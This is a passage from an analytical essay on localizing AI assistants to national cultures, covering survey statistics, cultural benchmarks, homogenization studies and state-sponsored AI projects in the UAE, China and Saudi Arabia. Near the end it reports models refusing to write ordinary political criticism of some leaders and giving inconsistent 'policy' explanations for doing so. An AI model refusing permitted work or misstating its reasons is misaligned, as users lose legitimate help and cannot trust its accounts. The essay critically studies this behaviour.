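| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

All twenty judges came from English-speaking countries, but the survey's grouping of the questions gave similar results. The importance people gave to family hardly varied between countries. Even on the topics where countries differed most, answers varied at least as much within countries as between them.

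For the share in the example above to be 31 percent, the two national averages would have to be about 3.4 points apart instead of 2. Even then, on sexuality, where country matters most, guessing from nationality which of two random people, one from each country, is more permissive would be wrong about 17 percent of the time. The guess would be wrong more often if the two countries' averages were closer together.

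### Why regions cluster by nation

There is also good evidence that regions of the same country tend to have similar values. If national borders made no difference, a region of Ghana would resemble a region of Mali about as often as it resembles another region of Ghana. Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, tested this with World Values Survey answers from 299 regions in 28 countries in Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the English-speaking world. They averaged the answers in each region and used a clustering program to group regions with similar profiles. Africa should have been the hardest case, since colonial powers drew most of its borders with little regard for who lived there. Of the 64 African regions, from seven countries, 58 grouped with other regions of their own country.

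This is compatible with the small shares in the previous studies, as the worked example shows. Suppose each of the two countries is divided into towns, and the answers of 50 people in each town are averaged. If towns in the same country differ only because of who happened to be sampled, the variance of the town averages within a country is 6.25/50, or 0.125, while the variance between the countries is still 1. The share of variance between countries therefore rises from 14 percent to 89 percent, though nobody has changed an answer. Real towns differ by more than sampling chance, so the real figure would be lower, but averaging always removes much of the individual variation and leaves the national difference in place.

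Taras and colleagues also used averages, but they probably found so much variation within countries because of who was in each sample. A sample in a published study may consist only of students, whereas a region contains students, clerks, managers and the unemployed in roughly the usual mixture.

The political scientist Christian Welzel, a vice-president of the World Values Survey Association, thinks researchers should look at averages. In *Nationology* (2021), a summary of a paper, he argues that culture is collective by definition, so focusing on differences between individuals contradicts the concept. He compares a nation to a gravitational field that pulls its members towards a central tendency. When researchers average people's values by town or region, he reports, nations account for most of the variation, and ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explain almost nothing more.

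Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, accepts the reasoning behind the regional test but doubts that regions are the right units. If a country has two ethnic groups with very different values, each spread evenly over its two regions, the regional averages will be the same, so the regions will cluster perfectly. Minkov and Hofstede used twelve regions for small, homogeneous Rwanda but five for large, diverse Ethiopia.

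He therefore repeated the test with ethnic and language groups, using 2014 and 2015 data from the Afrobarometer, a survey of African public opinion. In the 26 sub-Saharan countries where he could compare more than one group, 126 of 187 groups (67 percent) clustered with others from their own country, compared with 91 percent for the regions. Countries differed widely. In ten of them, including Botswana, Cameroon and Senegal, all the groups clustered together, while Uganda's 14 groups were spread over nine clusters, with no more than three in any one.

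The Ewe, who live on both sides of the border between Ghana and Togo, illustrate how mixed the picture is. Those in Ghana grouped with Ghana's Akan, Dagomba and Ga. Those in Togo grouped with the Mina and Ouatchi of Togo, but also with the Adja and Fon of Benin. Living in Ghana seems to have brought the Ewe there closer to their compatriots, while in Togo the border with Benin seems to have made little difference. But the Afrobarometer's questions are mainly about democracy and government, and people who live under the same government might agree about it without sharing much else.

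Minkov and Hofstede chose their 26 questions by trial and error, and van Pinxteren kept 32 that correlated with known differences between countries. Questions chosen this way are more likely to separate nations than a random set would be, so both percentages may somewhat overstate how closely values follow national borders.

Other researchers measure how far apart whole countries are. One method applies the fixation index, which biologists use to compare populations, to answers from the World Values Survey. The index, another between-group share, is 0 when two countries have the same distribution of answers and 1 only if everyone within each country agrees and the two countries disagree. Because it uses the whole distribution, it gives more information than a comparison of two averages. The resulting distances predict various psychological differences between countries, which would be unlikely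 if national culture were an illusion. By the same measure, regions of the United States are relatively alike. Regions of other large countries may be less so. *Is “regional culture” a meaningful concept?* reports a study of 18,768 people in 60 Russian regions, which differed in individualism along much the same lines as nations do.

### What an average can tell a developer

The evidence that values cluster by country counts against Narayan's remark that cultural labels are arbitrary, if she means that a label such as "Indonesian" gives no information about values. But the individual-level studies support her more important claim, that the label is not enough to predict what any one Indonesian thinks.

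A national average can help someone judge whether most people in a country would find a piece of advice odd. In the worked example, a random person from the lower-scoring country outscored a random person from the other country 29 times in 100. With random groups of 50 people from each country, the lower-scoring country's group would have the higher average only about three times in 100,000. Welzel can treat differences between individuals as noise because he wants to describe nations. But an assistant answers one person at a time, and for the Indonesian woman who has tried being patient with her brother for ten years, her distance from the national average is what matters.

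Welzel's result suggests that replacing "Indonesian" with a label such as "Javanese" or "Muslim" would help very little in describing people's values. In *Endogenous Partitions*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) used surveys from 81 countries between 1980 and 2020 to sort people into groups by their values alone. The variety of values within these groups was about a tenth of what remained when they sorted people by traits such as gender, income or ethnicity. Some of this gap is expected, since people grouped by their answers will naturally have similar answers, but its size shows how loosely the usual labels track what people value. Occupation may be a better guide for some values, if Taras and colleagues are right.

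### What people do not tell surveyors

All of these studies depend on people saying what they think, and in some countries that is dangerous. Suppose that 30 percent of a population would honestly answer 8 on a ten-point question about whether homosexuality can be justified, and the other 70 percent would answer 2. The average is 3.8 and the standard deviation about 2.7. If two in three of those who would answer 8 are afraid and answer 2 instead, the average falls to 2.6 and the standard deviation to 1.8. The country then looks more conservative, more united and further from more permissive countries than it is.

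Fear of the state is only one reason to hide an opinion. A wife whose husband is in the next room may not tell an interviewer what she thinks about obedience. People in liberal countries may also keep quiet about views their neighbours despise, though the penalties are rarely as severe. Survey answers are therefore not always distorted in the same direction. Authorities can also forbid a question, which leaves no answers to compare.

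The distortion is likely to be worst on sexuality and religion, because some states punish people for their sexual conduct or for leaving a faith. Palikot and colleagues also found the largest differences between countries on these topics. Some of the 31 and 26 percent may therefore reflect differences in what people dare to say, though nobody can tell how much from the answers alone.

Surveyors can partly get around people's reluctance to admit to sensitive views. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list with one sensitive statement added, then ask each person only how many of the statements they agree with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement. The method is designed to measure opinion in a population without revealing any single person's view.

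## Do models adapted to a culture flatten the differences within it?

To check whether an assistant has been adapted well to a country such as Indonesia, researchers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which they score and compare models. The answers that count as right have to come from people in that country, who disagree with one another. How the benchmark's makers handle that disagreement affects which models look well adapted.

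### How benchmarks handle disagreement

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 prominent benchmarks from an anthropologist's point of view and found six recurring faults:

- taking material from Reddit, X or Wikipedia, whose users are mostly Western, male and urban
- treating a country as a culture
- letting a few annotators, the people who label the answers, stand for a whole group
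- reducing moral judgement to survey scales or yes-or-no choices
- taking the majority's answer as the correct one
- removing the history and setting that give a situation its meaning

The researchers refer to 20 benchmarks, but their table of faults lists 21. According to the table, six equate nation with culture (BLEnD, CDEval, CulturalAtlas, LLM-GLOBE, SeaExam and X-FACTR). SeaExam, for instance, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. Six benchmarks treat the majority's answer as correct (CASA, CDEval, Moral Bench, Moral Stories, NormAd and Social Chemistry 101). Only CDEval has both faults, so ten of the 21 have neither.

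That is a better record than the article's tone suggests, but half of those ten test for stereotypes about groups and weren't designed to measure values. Of the seven benchmarks that reduce moral judgement to scales, six treat the majority view as correct. Social Chemistry 101 even collected explanations showing that people reason in different ways, but still trains models on the most common answer. The article uses a hand-picked set of benchmarks and doesn't claim that they represent the field. Still, treating the majority view as correct looks close to standard practice in the well-known tests of values.

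### Why the majority answer scores best

Suppose a country splits 70 to 30 on whether a grown son should let his father choose his career. Researchers test two models by comparing their answers with those of randomly chosen people. The first always gives the majority's answer, so it matches 70 percent of people. The second gives each answer as often as people do. It matches someone in the majority 70 percent of the time and someone in the minority 30 percent of the time, so it matches 58 percent of the time overall (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

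The second model describes the country perfectly but gets the lower score. If the benchmark counts only the majority's answer as correct, the gap widens, with the first model scoring 100 percent and the second 70.

Some benchmarks give partial credit for near misses, so the highest-scoring answer can be one that few people choose. Suppose that on a five-point question, 40 percent of people in a country choose 1, 40 percent choose 5, and 20 percent choose 3. A miss by two points gets half credit and a miss by four gets none. A model that always answers 3 then averages 0.6, while a model that always answers 1 averages 0.5. The model with the best score therefore makes a polarized country look moderate.

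A model that always gives the majority's answer also represents a rare kind of person. If ten questions each split a culture 70 to 30, and people's answers to different questions were unrelated, fewer than 3 people in 100 would side with the majority on all ten. Real answers are somewhat correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but this "typical" member of the culture would still be unusual.

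Other ways of scoring avoid the problem. On the test that Rystrøm and colleagues used, for example, a model does well by reproducing the split. But a developer could not simply build the second model into a product. Neither model has any information about the son who is asking, so an assistant that advised a random 30 percent of users to defy their fathers would match the national statistics but mislead more people than the first model would.

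### What a profile does to a model's answers

With profile conditioning the model does know something about him. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested whether it then serves individuals or just a more specific kind of typical person. They drew 1,000 respondents from the latest wave of the World Values Survey and 55 questions, five from each of eleven topics. Seven models answered the questions under three conditions:

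- **No profile.** The model knew nothing about the respondent and answered from its "general perspective".
- **Profile.** The model received the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.
- **Dialogue.** The model read a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments, which other models had written to suit the respondent's traits. It then answered on that person's behalf.

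The researchers measured fit as the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the respondent's own, averaged over all respondents. To measure homogenization, they grouped respondents by each trait in turn and found each group's median answer to every question. They counted a respondent as homogenized if the model's answers for that person were closer to the group's medians than the person's real answers were. The homogenization rate is the share of homogenized respondents, averaged over the six traits. For a human baseline, they replaced the model's answers with those of another member of the same group, which were closer to the medians about half the time.

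| Model | Fit, no profile | Fit, profile | Fit, dialogue | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69% | 47% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 81% | 32% |
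| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83% | 72% |

(The dialogue fit is the average of the career and investment conversations.)

Profiles improved the fit of five models and slightly worsened that of two. The five that improved all had homogenization rates above the human baseline, and Qwen2.5-72B, which had the best fit, homogenized the most. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the gains come from pulling people towards the typical member of their group. They call this alignment by stereotyping, and describe it as a paradox that the models that fit best also stereotype the most.

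The second claim is weaker than the first. The five models that improved ended up with almost the same fit, between 0.605 and 0.617, but their homogenization rates ranged from 55 to 83 percent. Llama-3.1-70B gained the most from profiles and had the lowest rate of the five. So a model can reach this level of fit without homogenizing four in five people.

To check that the pull was towards the respondents' own groups, the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rates. For the five models that improved, the real rate was higher than 95 percent of the shuffled rates on all six traits. This is good evidence that the models use the traits, but it doesn't show how strong the pull is, because with 1,000 respondents even a small difference can be statistically significant.

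### Stereotyping or lack of information?

Zhong and colleagues write of models that "sacrifice" individual distinctiveness, but a profile of six traits contains very little of it. Two clerks of the same age, class and schooling on the same continent look identical to the model even if they disagree about religion or abortion. The profile also omits the country, so one respondent, a 57-year-old clerk from Serbia, has the same location in his profile as a Swede would, "Europe".

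Anyone predicting with so little information should stay near the average. A forecaster guessing the temperature in Jakarta on a particular day next year will give the usual figure for the season, and the real temperature will nearly always be further from normal than the guess. A model that gave every respondent the group's median answers would score close to 100 percent on the homogenization measure, though giving those answers could be a sensible response to not knowing the person. The human baseline is 50 percent because it compares two people from the same group, either of whom is equally likely to be nearer the middle, so it is not a target for a predictor.

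The measure also makes erratic models look good. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest homogenization rate and the worst fit with a profile. Its answers were far from the group's medians but no closer to the answers of the people they were supposed to represent.

A similar problem affects the study's most hopeful result, that homogenization fell in all seven models when a dialogue replaced the profile. For GPT-5.1 it fell from 81 to 32 percent. The researchers suggest that a compact list of traits triggers a stereotype, while a conversation spreads the same information among details about the individual. But the dialogues also carried different information. In the sample they print, the Serbian clerk mentions his country. Other models wrote the conversations from the respondents' traits, so most of the individual detail was invented and unrelated to the real person's survey answers.

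Fit scores fell for five of the seven models when the dialogue replaced the profile and barely changed for a sixth. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, whose homogenization fell the most, fitted respondents worse when given the dialogue than when given no information about them. The two models' answers had moved away from the group's typical answers without getting closer to the individual respondent's.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. Three of the four models tested moved significantly further from the group's typical answers than they did with a profile. But the researchers again measured the distance from the group, not how close the answers came to the user's own values.

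Some of their results are harder to explain by a lack of information. When they had profiles, five of the seven models exaggerated the differences between groups, by up to 77 percent compared with the survey, which a cautious forecaster would not do. A model can exaggerate differences if it always picks the most likely answer. If 55 percent of the old and 45 percent of the young favour something, such a model will make all the old favour it and all the young oppose it.

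In a small extra experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 each respondent's profile along with a few statements about their values, taken from their own survey answers. Homogenization rose from 81 to 93 percent. The researchers treat the result as preliminary, and it may only mean that the statements made the answers less erratic. Still, it suggests that remembering a few facts about a user may not be enough to stop an assistant from treating them as a typical member of a group.

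The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. A model given a profile produces something like the typical answer for that profile, which is useful as a first guess but wrong about many people. Whether this is stereotyping depends on how the model responds to better information, which the survey format barely tests.

### Agreement among models and among people

Profile studies compare models with individuals one at a time. Researchers can also test whether a group of simulated people agree with one another as much as real people do. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) did this in *Carefully Considering Culture* with cultural consensus theory, a method anthropologists developed in the 1980s.

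The method resembles marking an exam without an answer key. If most students' answers agree closely, a teacher can work out the likely key from the pattern and tell which students know it best. An anthropologist does the same with a community's answers, then calculates how much of the pattern of agreement a single shared key explains. If the share is high, people largely hold one view of the subject, and if it is low, they are divided or have no common view.

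Pothugunta and Lalor applied this to World Values Survey answers on 12 subjects from five countries with little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five with more (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). They had ten models answer as someone from each country would, using six versions of the prompt, for 60 simulated respondents per country. They measured how often the simulated consensus matched the human one and whether it was stronger or weaker. Three kinds of failure stood out.

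On corruption and religion, the models found the right consensus but overstated its strength. In the more diverse countries, their consensus matched the human one on every religious question, but a single answer key explained about 17 percentage points more of the agreement among models than among people. Pothugunta and Lalor call this consensus inflation. Someone who relied on the models would correctly learn what most Mexicans believe but underestimate how many disagree.

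On science and technology and on economic values, the models also agreed with one another more than people did, but their consensus matched the human one on only 28 to 48 percent of questions. For a localized model, this is the worst of the three failures, because the agreement makes wrong answers look reliable.

On happiness and well-being, the models instead agreed much less than people did in the less diverse countries. This is little evidence about culture, because the questions were about whether the respondent's family had gone without food, medicine, cash income or shelter in the past year. Most people in Japan or the Netherlands presumably answer "never", while a model has no family and must guess.

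Overall, the models agreed more than people did on 10 of the 12 subjects in the diverse countries and on 8 of the 12 in the others. But on ethical values and norms, the subject closest to the moral advice an assistant might give, the models agreed less than people did in both groups of countries. This counts against the claim that models flatten differences on every subject.

But the simulated respondents were ten different models, including some small and old ones. If one model is permissive about abortion and another strict, the panel looks divided, even though each gives every user the same answer. People mostly talk to one assistant at a time, and its answers may vary much less than the panel's.

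However, two features of the test tend to make the models' answers more uniform. The prompts mostly asked how "someone from" a country would answer, which invites a typical reply. The researchers also set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their word choice, to zero. At that setting, a model with a 70 percent probability for one answer and 30 percent for another will give the first every time. Commercial assistants usually run with some randomness, so their answers would vary more, but that variation would be due to chance and would not reflect what different users believe.

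### Scores that change with the wording

All of these tests assume that a model's answer to a survey question reflects something stable. Rystrøm and colleagues had already found that stances shifted when they reworded a question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined this instability more closely in five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

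Researchers asked models 180 opinion questions and changed only the format, for example by listing the options from "not at all important" to "very important" instead of the reverse, or by asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the order of the options could therefore make a model look more Japanese or more Brazilian.

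In another experiment, Khan and colleagues examined an earlier finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues made the model choose between saving people in two countries, it showed preferences. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option for every pair of countries, so the forced choice had produced a ranking where the model had no preference.

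They also found that prompts telling a model to take on a country's perspective failed badly. The models' answers were on average about six times as far from the human answers as countries were from one another, and still about twice as far after the researchers optimized the prompts. This comparison is probably too harsh. If each country's position is an average of many people's answers, countries will lie close together, and a single real Indonesian would also be far from the Indonesian average. Khan and colleagues themselves say their work shows that broad conclusions from narrow tests are risky, not that cultural evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

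Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found similar instability, although most of their models were no newer than those that Khan and colleagues had tested. They asked twelve models ten survey questions in 30 wordings that varied in tone and in the persona the model was told to adopt. In 49 of 117 cases, the variation within a model's answers from wording and chance was larger than the differences between models that they were trying to measure. The true number may be lower, because the way they added the two sources of variation together probably overstates the total.

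Nguyen and Ahmad also placed the models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which positions countries by how traditional their values are and how much weight they give to self-expression over survival. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, while another model barely moved. Yet every model they could place landed in the self-expression half of the map. These tests support the general finding that models lean Western, but they often don't support precise claims about which country a model resembles.

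Profiles improved GPT-5.1's fit by only 0.029, and Zhong and colleagues repeated that test with identical prompts, so they can't rule out that another wording would erase the gain. The excess agreement is better supported, because studies with different models, prompts and measures found it. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) likewise reports that models answering as a typical person, or as someone from a given country, gave much more concentrated answers than people did.

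Models can be both too uniform and too changeable. When the wording of a prompt stays the same, a model's answers for different people are similar, and when the wording changes, those answers all shift together.

### From survey answers to products

None of these experiments tested a local version that a company had released. The closest evidence on further training is *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026), which trained six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries and then asked them to answer as particular people from those countries. Training improved the fit of all six models by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

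Training also made the answers much more alike. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model's answers differed between people from different countries. Human answers scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and all scored below 11 afterwards. The trained models chose the most common human answer more often than people did. On a question about how often one attends religious services, which had seven possible answers, the trained models' answers concentrated on the one that 39 percent of people had given.

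The scoring partly explains this. On the researchers' scale, the answers of two people from different countries score about 62 points for agreement, so a model that copied a random foreigner would score about the same. The trained version of Mistral-7B scored nearly 70 with answers that hardly varied. Developers who choose between training runs by fit alone would therefore tend to pick the flatter model.

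However, this study's diversity score compares people from different countries, so it mainly shows that training blurred the differences between nations. The models were also small, and each was trained on 14 countries at once, whereas a product like SEA-LION focuses on one region.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that models predicting how people in various societies judge everyday behaviour made the societies too similar. Prompting in the local language removed between 22 and 69 percent of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model. On this evidence, a model adapted to Indonesia may portray Indonesians as too much like one another and also too much like everyone else. This complicates the link with cultural essentialism, because Narayan's package picture treats cultures as both internally uniform and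 sharply separate, and these models reproduce only the uniformity.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) presents a way to train reward models, which score other models' answers, on preferences grouped by country. Its impact statement acknowledges that this risks "obscuring the views of internal minorities and reinforcing essentialist framings of culture".

Users of a real assistant mostly read prose, where flattening can look different. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), researchers had versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT translate maths word problems and adapt them to local cultures. The variety of names, foods and places fell in all 21 combinations of language and model. The average loss was about 0.2 bits, roughly the same as having 13 percent fewer equally common items. Each problem might look suitable on its own, but a pupil working through the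 whole set would keep seeing the same few names and dishes. The loss is modest and the problems don't concern anyone's values, but they are finished texts of a kind that a school might use.

Models that have not been localized also give the obvious example. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, asked for travel recommendations 280 times, and London was the only northern European city in the replies. Some of the sameness in a localized model may therefore come from the underlying model rather than the adaptation.

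A model whose survey answers flatten the differences within a culture won't necessarily do the same when it gives advice. A survey question with four options makes the model choose one and leave out everyone who would choose another. When advising on a family dispute, the model can describe two ways that people in the country handle it and ask which is closer to the user's own view. But a model that overestimates how much people agree may not mention the second way.

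These studies also don't test what happens when a user tells the model that she disagrees with the view it attributes to her culture, so they cannot show how a localized assistant would respond after the Indonesian woman explained that she had already tried patience for ten years.

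## Who decides what counts as the local values?

Developers who localize an assistant have to get their idea of the local values from somewhere, whether annotators, survey averages, religious or academic advisers, a national AI company or a government. Whichever source they use ends up representing the country, whether or not anyone there gave it that role. These sources differ in whose views they reflect and in how easily someone who disagrees can get them corrected.

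### Annotators, surveys and advisers

Aindriya Barua built ShhorAI, a tool that detects hate speech in Indian languages. In an interview in BehanBox's *The Biases And Blinkers Of Big Tech’s Language Models*, Barua argues that a model's bias depends on whose text developers collect and who labels it. Trolls use different language against an upper-caste actress than against a Dalit activist (Dalits are at the bottom of the caste order), so annotators who know only the first kind of abuse may miss the second. Barua's project examined 50,000 comments that social media platforms had left online and classified roughly half as hate speech. The platforms probably left some of these online because they understand the languages poorly, rather than because they define hate differently.

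Developers often have several annotators label each item and use the majority label. Suppose that 30 percent of a country's people would call a certain joke abusive. A majority of three annotators picked at random will label it abusive about 22 percent of the time, and a majority of five will do so about 16 percent of the time, so adding annotators makes the minority's view count for less. If the company instead recruits its three annotators from a group in which only 10 percent would call the joke abusive, such as graduates in the capital, the figure falls below 3 percent. The annotators may all have answered honestly, but the recruiter's choice of where to advertise largely determined the result.

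Barua instead let volunteers from communities that face several kinds of discrimination at once decide for themselves what counted as hate speech. They probably recognise such abuse better than most people, though other Indians would dispute some of their labels. Barua expects such disputes and mentions that Elon Musk considers "cis" a slur. People who use a finished model seldom learn who its annotators were or where they disagreed, so they don't know whose judgments to dispute.

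Surveys represent far more people. In a good national sample, a farmer's answer counts as much as a minister's, and anyone who doubts the result can check the published questions or run another survey. But respondents give their views on topics such as obedience or divorce, not on how they want an assistant to treat them. A man who tells an interviewer that obedience matters may still want frank advice about leaving his father's business.

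Advisers know things that surveys don't cover. They also tend to represent the part of a tradition they have studied or that gives them their standing, as the pandits did when British officials asked them whether scripture permitted widow-burning. A developer can repeat the officials' mistake of taking part of a tradition for the whole without consulting anybody. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a sample answer about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer describes jirgas as locally trusted, and adds that some rulings have drawn criticism for conflicting with national law or international human rights standards. This is much better than the rejected answer, which tells Afghans to replace jirgas with modern courts. But in the approved answer the community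 values the jirga and the standards for criticising it come from elsewhere, so a reader would not learn that a Pashtun woman might object to a council of male elders for reasons of her own.

### OpenAI's localization policy

Governments are now asking AI companies directly for local versions. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026), OpenAI reports that governments around the world want "sovereign AI" that they can build with the company, not just a translated product. It counts local languages, local laws and "cultural norms and values" as parts of local relevance. Its first named pilot is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the country's curricula and teaching methods.

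Under the policy, a few red lines apply to every OpenAI deployment, including those with governments. Other promises apply only when OpenAI offers a product such as ChatGPT directly to consumers. According to the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI encourages outside developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT accounts to keep these promises too, but does not require it.

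| OpenAI's commitment | Consumer ChatGPT | Versions run by other organizations |
|---|---|---|
| No use for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Yes | Encouraged |
| Localization does not change the balance of facts | Yes, apart from legal requirements | Encouraged |
| Answers flag what OpenAI has omitted or added | Yes | Encouraged |

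The legal exception matters even in consumer ChatGPT. If a country bans criticism of its ruler, OpenAI may leave that criticism out, but it promises to state in each such answer what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the information itself. Users would then know that something was missing and could look for it elsewhere.

An organization that builds on OpenAI's models has much more freedom. In one Model Spec example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is a plain no, with an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. The model is not supposed to apply hidden instructions in a way that misleads people, but there is an exception for instructions that a developer has marked confidential. OpenAI's usage policies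 still prohibit some forms of intentional deception.

This freedom has a reasonable defence. A church or a campaign group should be able to build an assistant that argues for its views, and anybody who dislikes it can open ordinary ChatGPT. The defence is weaker when the organization is a state, because someone who needs a permit cannot apply to a competing ministry, and a pupil does not choose his school's assistant.

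One of the Spec's best-known examples is less protected from localization than it seems. When a user asks about Tiananmen Square, the approved answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre and mentions that China censors discussion of them. But the rule behind the example, "No topic is off limits", has the lowest rank in the document, and OpenAI promises only that localization will not override higher-ranked rules. In consumer ChatGPT, the higher-ranked rule on objectivity would still count against an evasive answer, but a government that runs its own version could override both rules.

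### A ChatGPT for the UAE government

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in the Semafor article *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was adapting ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. People familiar with the project told him the new version would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials said the country's government would use it. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

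OpenAI's partner in the project was G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother, the government's national security adviser and the head of the country's largest sovereign wealth fund. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, had bought shares in OpenAI a few months earlier, and capital from the UAE might help OpenAI's next round of fundraising. These ties do not prove that money influenced the design, but they made G42 a weak check on the government's account of what Emiratis value.

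The project also used the word "local" for very different things. Fluency in Emirati Arabic helps nearly every Emirati who uses the product. Speech restrictions are laws, which people can look up. The political outlook was the monarchy's, and other Emiratis do not necessarily share it.

It is unclear whether such a version would cross OpenAI's red lines, which rule out using models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" and for eroding participation in civic processes. It would be hard to call it manipulation if civil servants used the assistant to draft letters in the government's usual style. The charge would be much stronger if residents asked whether a policy had worked and the assistant presented the ruling family's view as fact. OpenAI wrote the red lines and also decides how to apply them.

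The global version of ChatGPT was to remain available in the UAE. Albergotti reported that OpenAI planned to comply with Emirati laws prohibiting some content and to tell users when it did. In his example, someone asking about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might receive a message that the request violates the law.

The partnership has since grown in other directions. On 10 February, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced that it would work with Inception, a G42 company, to put AI into procurement and staff management, as part of the emirate's plan to become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. In November, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026), Abu Dhabi and OpenAI agreed to translate selected regulations into a form that AI systems can read,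 so that the systems can help officials check permit and certificate applications. Each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it, and officials make the final decision. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports that this initiative so far consists of one pilot, on food imports.

The National does not mention a ChatGPT with an Emirati political outlook. OpenAI may have dropped the idea, included it in another product or not announced it. The food-import pilot raises fewer worries about who speaks for local people, because an importer who thinks the system is wrong can read the regulation and argue about it, whereas no such text exists for a political line. Those worries may return, because Inception42 and OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement that covers education as well as government and business.

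### States that write the values themselves

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values". The same article forbids content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image. The Communist Party adopted the twelve core values in 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. These are so general that much depends on how officials interpret them.

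Saudi Arabia works through Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. In August 2025, Humain launched an assistant called Humain Chat, which runs on ALLaM, a model built for Arabic that began at the state's data and AI authority. Arabic speakers have good reason to want such a model, because American companies train on little Arabic text. But as with G42, a Saudi who thinks Humain has misjudged the nation's values would be contradicting the government.

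Elected governments also have to choose whose version to use. India is investing nearly 12 billion rupees in BharatGen, a programme to build language models in 22 official languages, but South Asia has more than 650. Leki Choden, a technologist from Bhutan whom BehanBox also interviewed, worries that a language spoken differently in each valley will end up with one "official" digital version, and that younger speakers will adjust their speech to what the software can process. She asks whether linguists, governments, educators, elders or ordinary speakers should decide which version is correct. An official list is easier to defend when voters can replace the people who drew it up, but a small language community may never have enough votes to do so.

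A state can influence a model even without a contract. Fortune (2026) describes a peer-reviewed study in *Nature* that found that Chinese state-controlled media enter the training data of AI models and can affect their answers about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Someone writing in Chinese might mistake such an answer for the general opinion of Chinese speakers, although state media helped to shape it.

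The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found a similar pattern across many countries. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, asked ten models for protest flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 percent of requests about countries that permit it. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, so the restrictive laws did not apply to them. Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand because of Thailand's lèse-majesté law, which makes insulting the monarchy a crime. Some models refused to write flyers against Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, claiming to have a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote them against Donald Trump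 or King Charles.

The Board used a small number of prompts and could not determine the cause. Some refusals may have come from concern for the user, since one model warned that protest materials could put people at risk. That would be sensible advice for someone in Bangkok, but for someone in Sydney the refusals effectively applied a Thai law that Thais cannot freely criticise.

### Selective labelling in China's official values

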